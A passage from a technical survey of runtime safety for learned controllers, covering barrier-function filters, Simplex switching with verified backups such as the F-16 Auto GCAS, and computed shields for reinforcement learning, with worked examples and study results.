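Here $x$ is the present state, $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $U$ is the set of actions the hardware can perform, and $f$ is the model that predicts the next state. If $u_{\text{prop}}$ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

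When the condition has the simple form $a\cdot u\ge b$ and the hardware limits don't matter, a proposal that breaks it becomes

$$u^*=u_{\text{prop}}+\frac{b-a\cdot u_{\text{prop}}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

The formula moves the action straight to the edge of what the condition allows. For example, if a robot is heading diagonally towards a wall, the filter reduces its speed towards the wall without changing its speed along the wall.

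A filter can enforce several limits by giving each its own $h$ and condition, as in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025). The combined problem can take too long to solve while the machine is moving.

### When no action qualifies

The filter's optimisation may have no solution. Braking might avoid an obstacle in front but cause a collision from behind, or the only safe correction might need more force than the motors can produce. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) explain that designers have to check that a suitable action exists at every point of the safe set, which is difficult when the controls have limits.

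One remedy is to define the safe set using a backup controller that is known to work, so that the backup's action always meets the safety conditions. Van Wijk and colleagues mix the proposed action with the backup's action, using the smallest share of the backup that meets those conditions. Their formula gives this share directly, which suits aircraft with little computing power.

Vamsi and colleagues instead use a filter that never exceeds the limits on the motors and steering but may break the barrier condition in return for a penalty. The filter found an action at all 74,590 steps for which they recorded the solver's results. That is better than returning nothing, but some of those actions may have been unsafe. The safety limit is again enforced only through a penalty, and the filter breaks it in the most dangerous states. Engineers should at least record how often that happens.

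### Crashes that turn into stalls

Vamsi and colleagues had no ready-made formula for $h$ for the racing car in that study, so they trained a neural network to compute it. They first learned a model of the car from simulated driving. For each sampled state, they used the model to try 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking hard while steering left. A state counted as safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds.

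The network wrongly scored 1.7% of unsafe obstacle states as safe in a check on new data. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 eliminated these errors in the sample, though that does not prove that there are none outside it.

The team then simulated races at 4 m/s on 200 new track layouts. The planner alone crashed or left the track on 12 layouts, and with the filter it did so on none. But the car stalled on 31 layouts with the filter, up from 20, and completed 169, up from 168. In effect, the filter replaced crashes with stalls. That is a clear gain for a car on a track, but stalling could itself be dangerous for an aircraft.

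A second filter in the same test shows how much a filter's safety depends on its model of the car. Its formula was based on a simpler car, without sliding tyres or motor delays. With this filter, the car was unsafe on 70 of the 200 layouts, almost six times as many as with no filter.

Vamsi and colleagues also cut the tyres' friction on 16 layouts, first by 15% and then by 30%, without giving the learned filter this information. With the 15% cut, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and the filtered system on none. With the 30% cut, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and the filtered system on 1. The larger cut matches the loss of braking in the wall example, yet the filter still helped. One likely reason is that the planner rarely needed the car's full grip. Sixteen layouts are too few to be conclusive, and the whole study was in simulation. At 6 m/s the front tyres reached their limit,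 and the filter steered the car into the wall.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A formula for an imminent spill is hard to write, so the team trained the filters on camera images that people had labelled as spilled or not spilled. They ran 60 trials with each filter, 20 from each of three starting positions.

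Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. A filter that switched to a separate safety policy whenever danger seemed close prevented every spill, but it left the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%.

The team's own filter, LatentCBF, made smaller corrections and raised the success rate to 80%, again with no spills. To choose a small correction, a filter needs a score that shows which of several actions is slightly safer. Training with only the labels "spilled" and "not spilled" tends to produce a score that hardly changes until just before a spill, so the team trained the score to change gradually. They also included the task policy's actions in the training data, because a filter trained only on cautious behaviour scores other actions inaccurately.

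LatentCBF has no formal guarantee because its model and safety score are both learned. By the rule of three, 60 trials without a spill are compatible with a spill rate of about 5%. The robot also stalled in 60% of trials from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed it into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

### Training a policy with its filter

If a policy is trained without its filter, the filter's corrections can leave it in unfamiliar situations. Training the two together could address this, but the policy may then come to rely on the filter.

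In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained one policy with no protection, one with a filter that corrected its actions, one with a reward penalty for proposing unsafe actions, and one with both the filter and the penalty. They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
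|---|---|---|
| No protection | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than the policy trained with no protection. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes throughout training, so there was little to discourage them. The penalty discouraged them by reducing the reward whenever the filter had to step in.

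Yang and colleagues want policies that work without a filter, partly because noisy sensors make filters hard to run on humanoid robots. Their method helped a real humanoid climb steps 30 cm high, which a policy trained without it could not climb. But in the simulated test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, so the training did not replace the filter's hard boundary.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then kept the filter on while training the playing policy.

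The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its simulated games. Policies that received the same filter only after training won between 40.5% and 53.5%. They kept proposing unsafe moves, and the constant corrections made them play worse. The policy trained with the filter had learned to propose moves that needed less correction.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, with perfect filters, training this way can produce a policy that an opponent who also plays safely cannot exploit. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. Their own filter was not perfect, since the robot still broke a safety rule in about 10% of simulated games. In real games against a person, the robot stayed safe in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

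Training a policy with the filter makes sense if the filter will always be running. But the policy and the filter are then no longer independent barriers, because a policy that relies on its filter may be especially dangerous without it. If the filter fails, the system should stop using the policy.

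## Handing control to a verified backup

A system that stops using its learned policy still needs something to control the machine. The Simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that chooses between them. The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, the general name for checking and correcting a controller while it operates. (Filters that adjust a proposed action are another form.)

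Engineers first proposed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. It only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). A delivery robot's backup, for example, might only brake.

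### One switching decision

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) simulates a small rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A neural network chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, and the backup starts by braking as hard as it can. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and its brakes slow it by 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m to stop. It must also keep 0.2 m of clearance, plus 1 cm for any part of an obstacle that sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the backup can therefore take over safely if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

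The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can recover. This region may be smaller than the safe set, since a more capable controller might steer around an obstacle that is too close for the backup to avoid by braking.

Suppose an obstacle is 0.50 m straight ahead and the network proposes to continue at top speed. One step would take the rover 0.08 m closer, leaving 0.42 m, so the switch accepts. At the next decision, another step would leave only 0.34 m, so the switch hands control to the backup, which stops the rover 0.22 m from the obstacle.

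The prediction has to cover one step with the network in control and then the whole stop, which takes another 0.5 seconds. If this prediction horizon were only 0.3 seconds, the rover would still be moving at its end, and the switch could accept an action that left too little room to stop.

Delays make the decision harder. Suppose each sensor reading is 0.1 seconds old and the brakes take 0.05 seconds to respond. When the sensor reads 0.50 m, the obstacle is actually 0.42 m away. If the switch ignores the delays, it accepts the network's action as before. By the time it calls the backup and the brakes respond, the rover is 0.30 m from the obstacle, and it stops 0.10 m away, half the intended clearance.

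To prevent this, the switch should accept the action only if

$$\ell\ \ge\ v(\tau_s+\Delta t+\tau_b)+\frac{v^2}{2a}+c.$$

Here $\ell$ is the sensor reading, $v$ the speed, $\tau_s$ the age of the reading, $\Delta t$ the time until the next decision, $\tau_b$ the response time of the brakes, $a$ the braking power and $c$ the clearance. At top speed the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.61 m. Without delays it would be 0.49 m.

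If the machine's motion is uncertain, the switch can use reachability analysis to compute every state the machine might reach. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this method to autonomous vehicles. It treats the switch as the hardest part of a Simplex design because the switch needs a clear boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### Why the learned part needs no proof

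If the rover starts in the recoverable region, it stays there and never collides, because no state in the region is a collision. At each step, the switch accepts the network's action only if the next state is also in the region. Otherwise the backup acts, and engineers have proved that the backup keeps the rover in the region if the rover is already there.

As with a safety filter, this holds whatever the network proposes, so a team can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this kind of design. In 2020, Cofer said the goal was to develop the approach until the US aviation regulator would let developers change the complex software without recertifying the aircraft.

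The proof depends on the sensors, the model of the rover and the switch. If the network runs on the same computer as the switch and crashes that computer, the proof no longer applies. An update can also make the system useless while keeping it safe, because a bad network may trigger the backup so often that the rover never reaches its target. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

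### A backup for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the most successful systems of this kind, supervises a human pilot rather than a learned model. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground when, for example, they faint in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

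The backup is a single manoeuvre in which the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the software continuously compares a predicted flight path with a ground profile from onboard elevation data. The manoeuvre begins when the predicted path touches the ground profile. Hobbs and colleagues specify that the predicted path is the one the aircraft would follow during the recovery, and that a buffer is added to the terrain.

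Testers could repeat this one manoeuvre many times, but they could not do the same for everything a pilot might do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 hours of test flights with about 1,600 automatic recoveries. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over 1,600 recoveries is compatible with a failure rate of about one in 530.

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out above 17,000 feet while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A voice warning sounded, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second, so a delay of about three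 seconds would probably have been fatal.

The student woke during the dive, saw the ground and pulled up, but the system had already started its manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes his pull as adding to it. He deserves some credit for the recovery, but he might well have been too late on his own.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The higher count is probably more up to date. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated it in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These rescues are good evidence that the system works in service, but they do not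 show how often it has failed or intervened needlessly.

### Why needless interventions matter

The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. But if false alarms led half of all pilots to turn it off, and those pilots were otherwise as likely to crash as the others, it would prevent only 49%.

Concern about needless interventions shaped the design. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering, and preventing collisions. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery.

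The designers also needed a way to tell a needless intervention from a timely one. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still avoided the ground. They used these results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS takes over with less than 1.5 seconds left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system is not interfering.

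This threshold limits how cautious the switch can be. Engineers could allow for errors in the map or the aircraft's position by starting every recovery earlier, but the allowances together must fit within 1.5 seconds. Pilots who need to fly very low can select smaller buffers, which give them less protection.

The same trade-off applies to learned controllers. A car whose switch triggers hard braking even when uncertainty is slight could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and its owner would have a good reason to disable the backup.

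### Returning control to the network

In early Simplex designs, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. That may be acceptable after a rare emergency, but a rover that often meets obstacles needs a way to resume its journey. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network automatically.

For the rover, control returns to the network when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The backup takes over at about half that distance, so the rover does not keep switching between the two controllers. For other machines, the software simulates the network's next few actions and returns control only if none of them would trigger the backup again.

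Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, and the software simulates each one for one step without carrying it out. If the backup could not recover from the result, the network receives a large penalty.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The team then tested the network without its backup in 1,000 runs, each from a different starting position. Before retraining, the network took an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it took an unrecoverable action in 8 and reached the target in 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had encountered.

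The team also tested the method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. They deliberately gave the network too little training. The backup, which turns off the insulin pump, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

These are large improvements, but 8 unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs is still far too many to justify removing the rover's backup. The retraining also relies on the same model as the switch. If that model mispredicts how a patient responds to insulin, the network can learn a dangerous dose and the switch can let it through.

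### Checking plans while the system runs

Proving a backup safe is hard for some problems, such as keeping 15 aircraft apart on crossing paths. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof. The main controller and the backup can both be wrong, as long as the switch checks their plans correctly.

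The system always stores a plan, a list of commands that keeps the machine safe indefinitely. For the aircraft, the first stored plan is to fly in separate circles forever. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup builds a new plan that starts with it. The switch simulates this new plan. If the plan would keep the machine safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored one and the machine carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command in the old plan.

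This keeps the machine safe because every stored plan has passed the check, and what remains of a safe plan after one step is also safe. A switch that rejected every new plan would also keep the machine safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller stays in control throughout if it always leaves a way to safety and the backup and the switch always detect it.

In simulations, F-16s flew across a circle towards one another. The backup used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft on their own, two came within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near-collision. With the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, Black-Box Simplex kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. It kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

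Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. With four aircraft, the networks alone sent the aircraft on large detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended paths, and the smallest distance between them was 1,600 feet.

A margin of half a foot was enough only because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the switch predicted. In a simpler test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for errors in position and motion by computing all the states the robots might reach. The computation took about 2 milliseconds, but they considered such calculations intractable for large systems with more complicated motion.

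Computing time could be a problem even without these allowances. The flight simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in the two seconds between decisions. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, but they would keep following an old plan, perhaps flying in circles.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

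In the taxiing demonstration by Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace, the neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One uses GPS, another detects the line in images, and the third uses acceleration measurements. The software relies on the monitor whose estimate has the least uncertainty.

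If the aircraft seems likely to stray too far, the system can slow or stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

Collins Aerospace demonstrated the monitors on a Boeing taxiing system with a simulated defect in the learned component. To provoke errors, the team ran a network trained only on morning images at four in the afternoon, and one trained only on afternoon images at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and the aircraft stayed safe. The monitors can catch the kind of error the team created, but there were too few runs to estimate how often they would miss one.

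Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because conventional software can find a painted line. It is much harder for a car in city traffic, because a monitor that recognises pedestrians would probably itself need a neural network.

### When the backup cannot help

The switch can hand over control too late if it relies on a wrong assumption about the surroundings. The reachability study of autonomous vehicles assumes that another vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 10 m behind the other. Under this assumption, the gap stays the same and the switch does not act. If the front car instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The car behind can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop but has only 35 m, and it crashes even if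 its backup reacts at once.

Two backups can also interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. If separate systems handle the two dangers, avoiding the ground first may take the aircraft into the forbidden area. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more to develop.

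A fault that disables the main controller may disable the backup too. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot reported that his mission computer had malfunctioned, and his aircraft then disappeared off the coast. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. But a former F-16 instructor argued in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it uses that computer's data.

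Shared sensors cause the same problem. Each sensor on Phan and colleagues' rover reports its maximum range of 2 m when it finds no obstacle. A broken sensor that reported the same value would mislead both the network and the switch. Auto GCAS has separate checks for faulty equipment, since a navigation error could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If it detects a fault in a subsystem it needs, it does not start a recovery, which is sensible but leaves the pilot without protection.

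Finally, the backup has to work from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. The artificial pancreas can stop giving insulin, but it cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. If the switch happens only once the patient's blood sugar is too low, turning off the pump will not prevent harm. Similarly, Auto GCAS does not start its manoeuvre if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow.

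A switch that avoids needless interventions waits until the backup can only just recover. The backup will therefore usually take over at the edge of its recoverable region, so engineers need to test it from there, with realistic delays and sensor errors.

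## Shields computed from a model of the environment

The filter for the car near the wall needed a formula for stopping distance, and Auto GCAS needed a recovery manoeuvre that engineers had designed. If engineers can describe the environment as a finite list of states and moves, a program can compute the safe set. The result is a shield, a safety filter that lists the allowed actions in every state. As with other safety filters, its guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right.

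### Building a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the example of a drone that delivers packages in windy weather. Engineers first write down the safety property, such as "the drone never hits a building". If the property involves time, they add memory to the state. For "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", a timer is enough, because running out of time becomes another unsafe state.

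They then build a model that contains only what matters for safety. It includes the drone's position, for example, but not its destination. Leaving things out can make the model much smaller. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins in a maze and avoids a ghost. The maze has 28 free cells, so up to 268 million patterns of remaining coins are possible for each position of the player and the ghost. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, and without them the model has only 4,624 states.

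The simplest kind of shield treats the environment as an opponent. The model lists every outcome that each action could have and ignores how likely each one is. An algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if every available action could lead to an unsafe or already marked state, and it repeats this until a round adds nothing. If $D_0$ is the set of unsafe states, each round computes

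$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_k\}.$$

Suppose a grid has columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and everything else is open. At each step the drone flies one cell north or east, but the wind may push it one cell northeast instead.

| Cell | Flying north can end in | Flying east can end in | Result |
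|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | marked in round 1 |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | marked in round 1 |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | marked in round 2 |
| 4C | 4D or 5D | 5C or 5D | only north allowed |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | only north allowed |
| 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | only north allowed |

A third round finds nothing new, so the algorithm stops. The shield allows both actions in the other open cells. Cell 3A is dangerous even though it doesn't touch the building, because two pushes from the wind would take the drone to 4B and then into 5C.

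A drone that starts in an unmarked cell never crashes. Every unmarked cell has at least one action whose outcomes are all unmarked, since the algorithm would otherwise have marked the cell. The shield allows exactly these actions, so it never blocks an action that is safe whatever the wind does. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

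A shield can mask the forbidden actions, so that the policy chooses only among the allowed ones. The learning algorithm then updates the policy using the action it chose. Several common algorithms have versions that support masking.

The other way is to let the policy propose any action and have the shield overwrite the unsafe ones. This works with almost any algorithm, but it can distort learning. Suppose the policy proposes flying east from 4C, the shield substitutes north, and the drone then delivers its package. If the algorithm credits the reward to flying east, the policy will propose east more often. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone actually took. Overwriting can also slow exploration, so they suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one or with the policy's second choice.

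In the first experiment, a simulated drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision, and the shield offered only safe actions. Over five training runs, the shielded drone never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but it had to learn to avoid collisions by crashing during training.

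The shield handled the hard part of this task, which was avoiding the second drone. In tasks that are difficult for other reasons, a shield may help learning less or even slow it down, since a strict shield can prevent the policy from gaining useful experience.

### Allowing a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can rule out every action. If a sensor might fail at any moment, for instance, an opponent would make it fail at the worst one. A probabilistic shield instead limits the chance of harm. Let $r_h(s)$ be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For any other state, $r_0(s)=0$ and

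$$r_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ and then acting as safely as possible. A shield with limit $\varepsilon$ allows the action if this risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the wind diverts the drone on the grid 5% of the time. From 4B, flying north has a 5% risk of a crash and otherwise brings the drone to safety. From 4A, the drone has to take that risk twice, so the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. From 3A, a drone flying north crashes only if the wind diverts it twice in a row, so the risk is 0.25%. The first shield kept the drone out of 3A, but a shield that allows a crash risk of up to 3% would let it in.

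The horizon $h$ is usually finite, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step can add up to near certainty. Engineers might set it to the length of a mission or the life of a battery. A short horizon can hide danger. With $h=1$, for example, cell 3A appears to have no risk.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated a choice between two 100-step roads, one safe and one that gave a higher reward but could end in an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the policy take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of journeys were unsafe, compared with none at a horizon of 100 steps.

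Könighofer and colleagues' second drone experiment tested three risk limits over a 20-step horizon in a simulated city where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way round them. The drones with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the one with a limit of zero. Lower limits led to fewer crashes.

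### When small risks add up

These shields judge each step separately. Suppose the limit is 0.1 over a four-step mission, and a shortcut has a risk of 0.08 each time the drone takes it. The shield allows the shortcut at the first step, because the drone could fly safely afterwards. At the second step the same reasoning applies, since the calculation ignores risks that the drone has already survived. If the policy takes the shortcut four times, the total risk is

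$$1-0.92^4\approx 0.28,$$

almost three times the limit. The shield guarantees that a safe continuation exists, but it doesn't make the policy follow one.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and accept it, because shields that count past risks tend to be cautious and hard to compute. That may be reasonable when a policy seldom chooses risky actions, but a shield that ignores past risks is a poor basis for a claim about a whole mission. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), an unshielded policy for managing a device's power had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state. The chance was still 47.9% with a shield that checked only how much each action added to the risk, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%.

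Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can always enforce a risk limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a drone's risk of crashing must not exceed 50%, and the wind blows it into a left or a right street with equal probability. In each street, one of the available moves always ends in a crash. A policy that makes this move in only one of the streets has a 50% risk, which is within the limit, but a policy that makes it in both always crashes. The shield observes only one flight, so it cannot tell what the policy would have done in the other street. To enforce the limit, it has to block the move in at least one street, and it then interferes with a policy that makes the move only in that street and was within the limit.

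Their remedy starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds choices from recorded behaviour one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the power-management task, this shield kept the risk to 1%, 5% and 9.7% under the three limits. It allowed 79% to 91% of the policy's actions, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerated no risk. On models with up to 87,000 states, their shields made at least 700 checks a second.

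### A violation budget

Another repair is to give the policy a budget of risk at the start and carry what remains from step to step. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this method for environments with known probabilities. If the remaining budget is $y$, the policy chooses an action $a$ and a new budget $v(s')$ for each state that could come next. The shield requires

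$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge\beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, with no time limit. An unsafe state always needs a budget of 1.

With a starting budget of 0.1, the drone can take the shortcut once. The 8% risk of a crash uses 0.08 of the budget, which leaves 0.02 for the 92% of cases without a crash. If the drone doesn't crash, its next budget is therefore 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022, which is too small for a second use at a risk of 0.08. The policy could still take the shortcut again with a probability of about 27%, which would use up the remaining budget.

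The budget never rises on average and equals 1 in an unsafe state, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. The method also avoids the problem of the two streets, because the policy must divide its budget between them before the wind blows. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that the best policy under an exact shield of this kind is also the best of all safe policies.

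The values of $\beta$ must not be too low. The usual algorithm starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping it early would understate the risk. The researchers therefore use an algorithm that also calculates an upper bound.

In simulated tests, the policy stayed within its risk limit throughout training, including in a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. It also earned more reward than two standard methods that limit expected cost during training. But learning was usually slightly slower than without a shield, and much slower in a task where the direct route crossed lava and the policy had to find a safe way round.

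### Learning the probabilities from data

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities. Suppose they record 1,000 moves on the grid and the wind diverts the drone in 50 of them. The best estimate is 5%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, a standard choice for counts, runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. A model with many probabilities needs wider intervals than this for all of them to contain the true values at once with 95% confidence.

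A robust MDP replaces each probability with a set of possible values, such as this interval. The shield then assumes the worst values in the set. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible distributions over next states, the robust Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ updates a risk estimate $\beta$ by

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s)=\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

and keeps it at 1 for unsafe states. If applying the operator doesn't raise $\beta$ anywhere, then $\beta$ never understates the worst-case risk. On the grid, assuming 6.5% instead of 5% raises the risk from 4A from 9.75% to about 12.6%. With a limit of 10%, a shield that used the best estimate would accept a drone starting there, and a robust shield would not.

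*Robust Shielding* combines this worst case with the violation budget and proves two main results. The first is soundness, which means that if the initial $\beta$ is within the limit, every policy the shield allows keeps the total risk within the limit, whichever probabilities in the sets are the true ones. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence.

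The second result is that the shield sacrifices little reward. Let $\lambda$ be the risk limit, $\beta_0$ the calculated risk at the start, and $\Delta$ the largest amount by which $\beta$ overstates the risk. Suppose the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$. For every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the sets, the shield allows one that earns at most

$$2B\,\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\lambda-\beta_0}$$

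less. For example, if $B$ is 100, $\Delta$ is 0.001 and the starting risk is 0.049 below the limit, the loss is at most 4. If $\beta$ is exact, there is no loss. This theorem requires each history in the reduced model to match only one history in the full environment. Pac-Man meets this condition, because the player's path determines which coins remain.

The comparison covers only policies that are safe under every probability in the sets. With little data, the sets are wide, so the comparison may exclude policies that are safe in the real environment. Another theorem bounds the resulting loss, which shrinks as the data grows.

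Data alone cannot rule out a move that nobody has seen. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples without a particular kind of gust are compatible with a probability as high as 0.03%. Engineers must therefore either know which moves are possible or assume a minimum probability for any move that exists. If they assume 1%, they can rule out further moves once the lower confidence limits for the observed ones add up to more than 99%. Assuming a minimum is risky in safety work because the most harmful events may be rarer than that.

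Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested their shields on six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields based on best estimates often earned high rewards, but they often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit but earned less when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were too wide to build a shield with few samples. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm the strictest limit of 1%, so the proof is better evidence than the tests. The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state, because it would be impractical to collect so many samples on a real system, such as a drone flying in the wind beside a building.

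### Old records and changing shields

Sometimes the only data comes from a policy that is already in use. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such records. They assume that they know which moves are possible, and calculate the margin around each estimated probability from the number of samples $N$ and the permitted chance of error $\delta$:

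$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a 5% estimate becomes a range from 0.7% to 9.3%. This formula is simple, but it gives much wider intervals than Clopper-Pearson for rare events.

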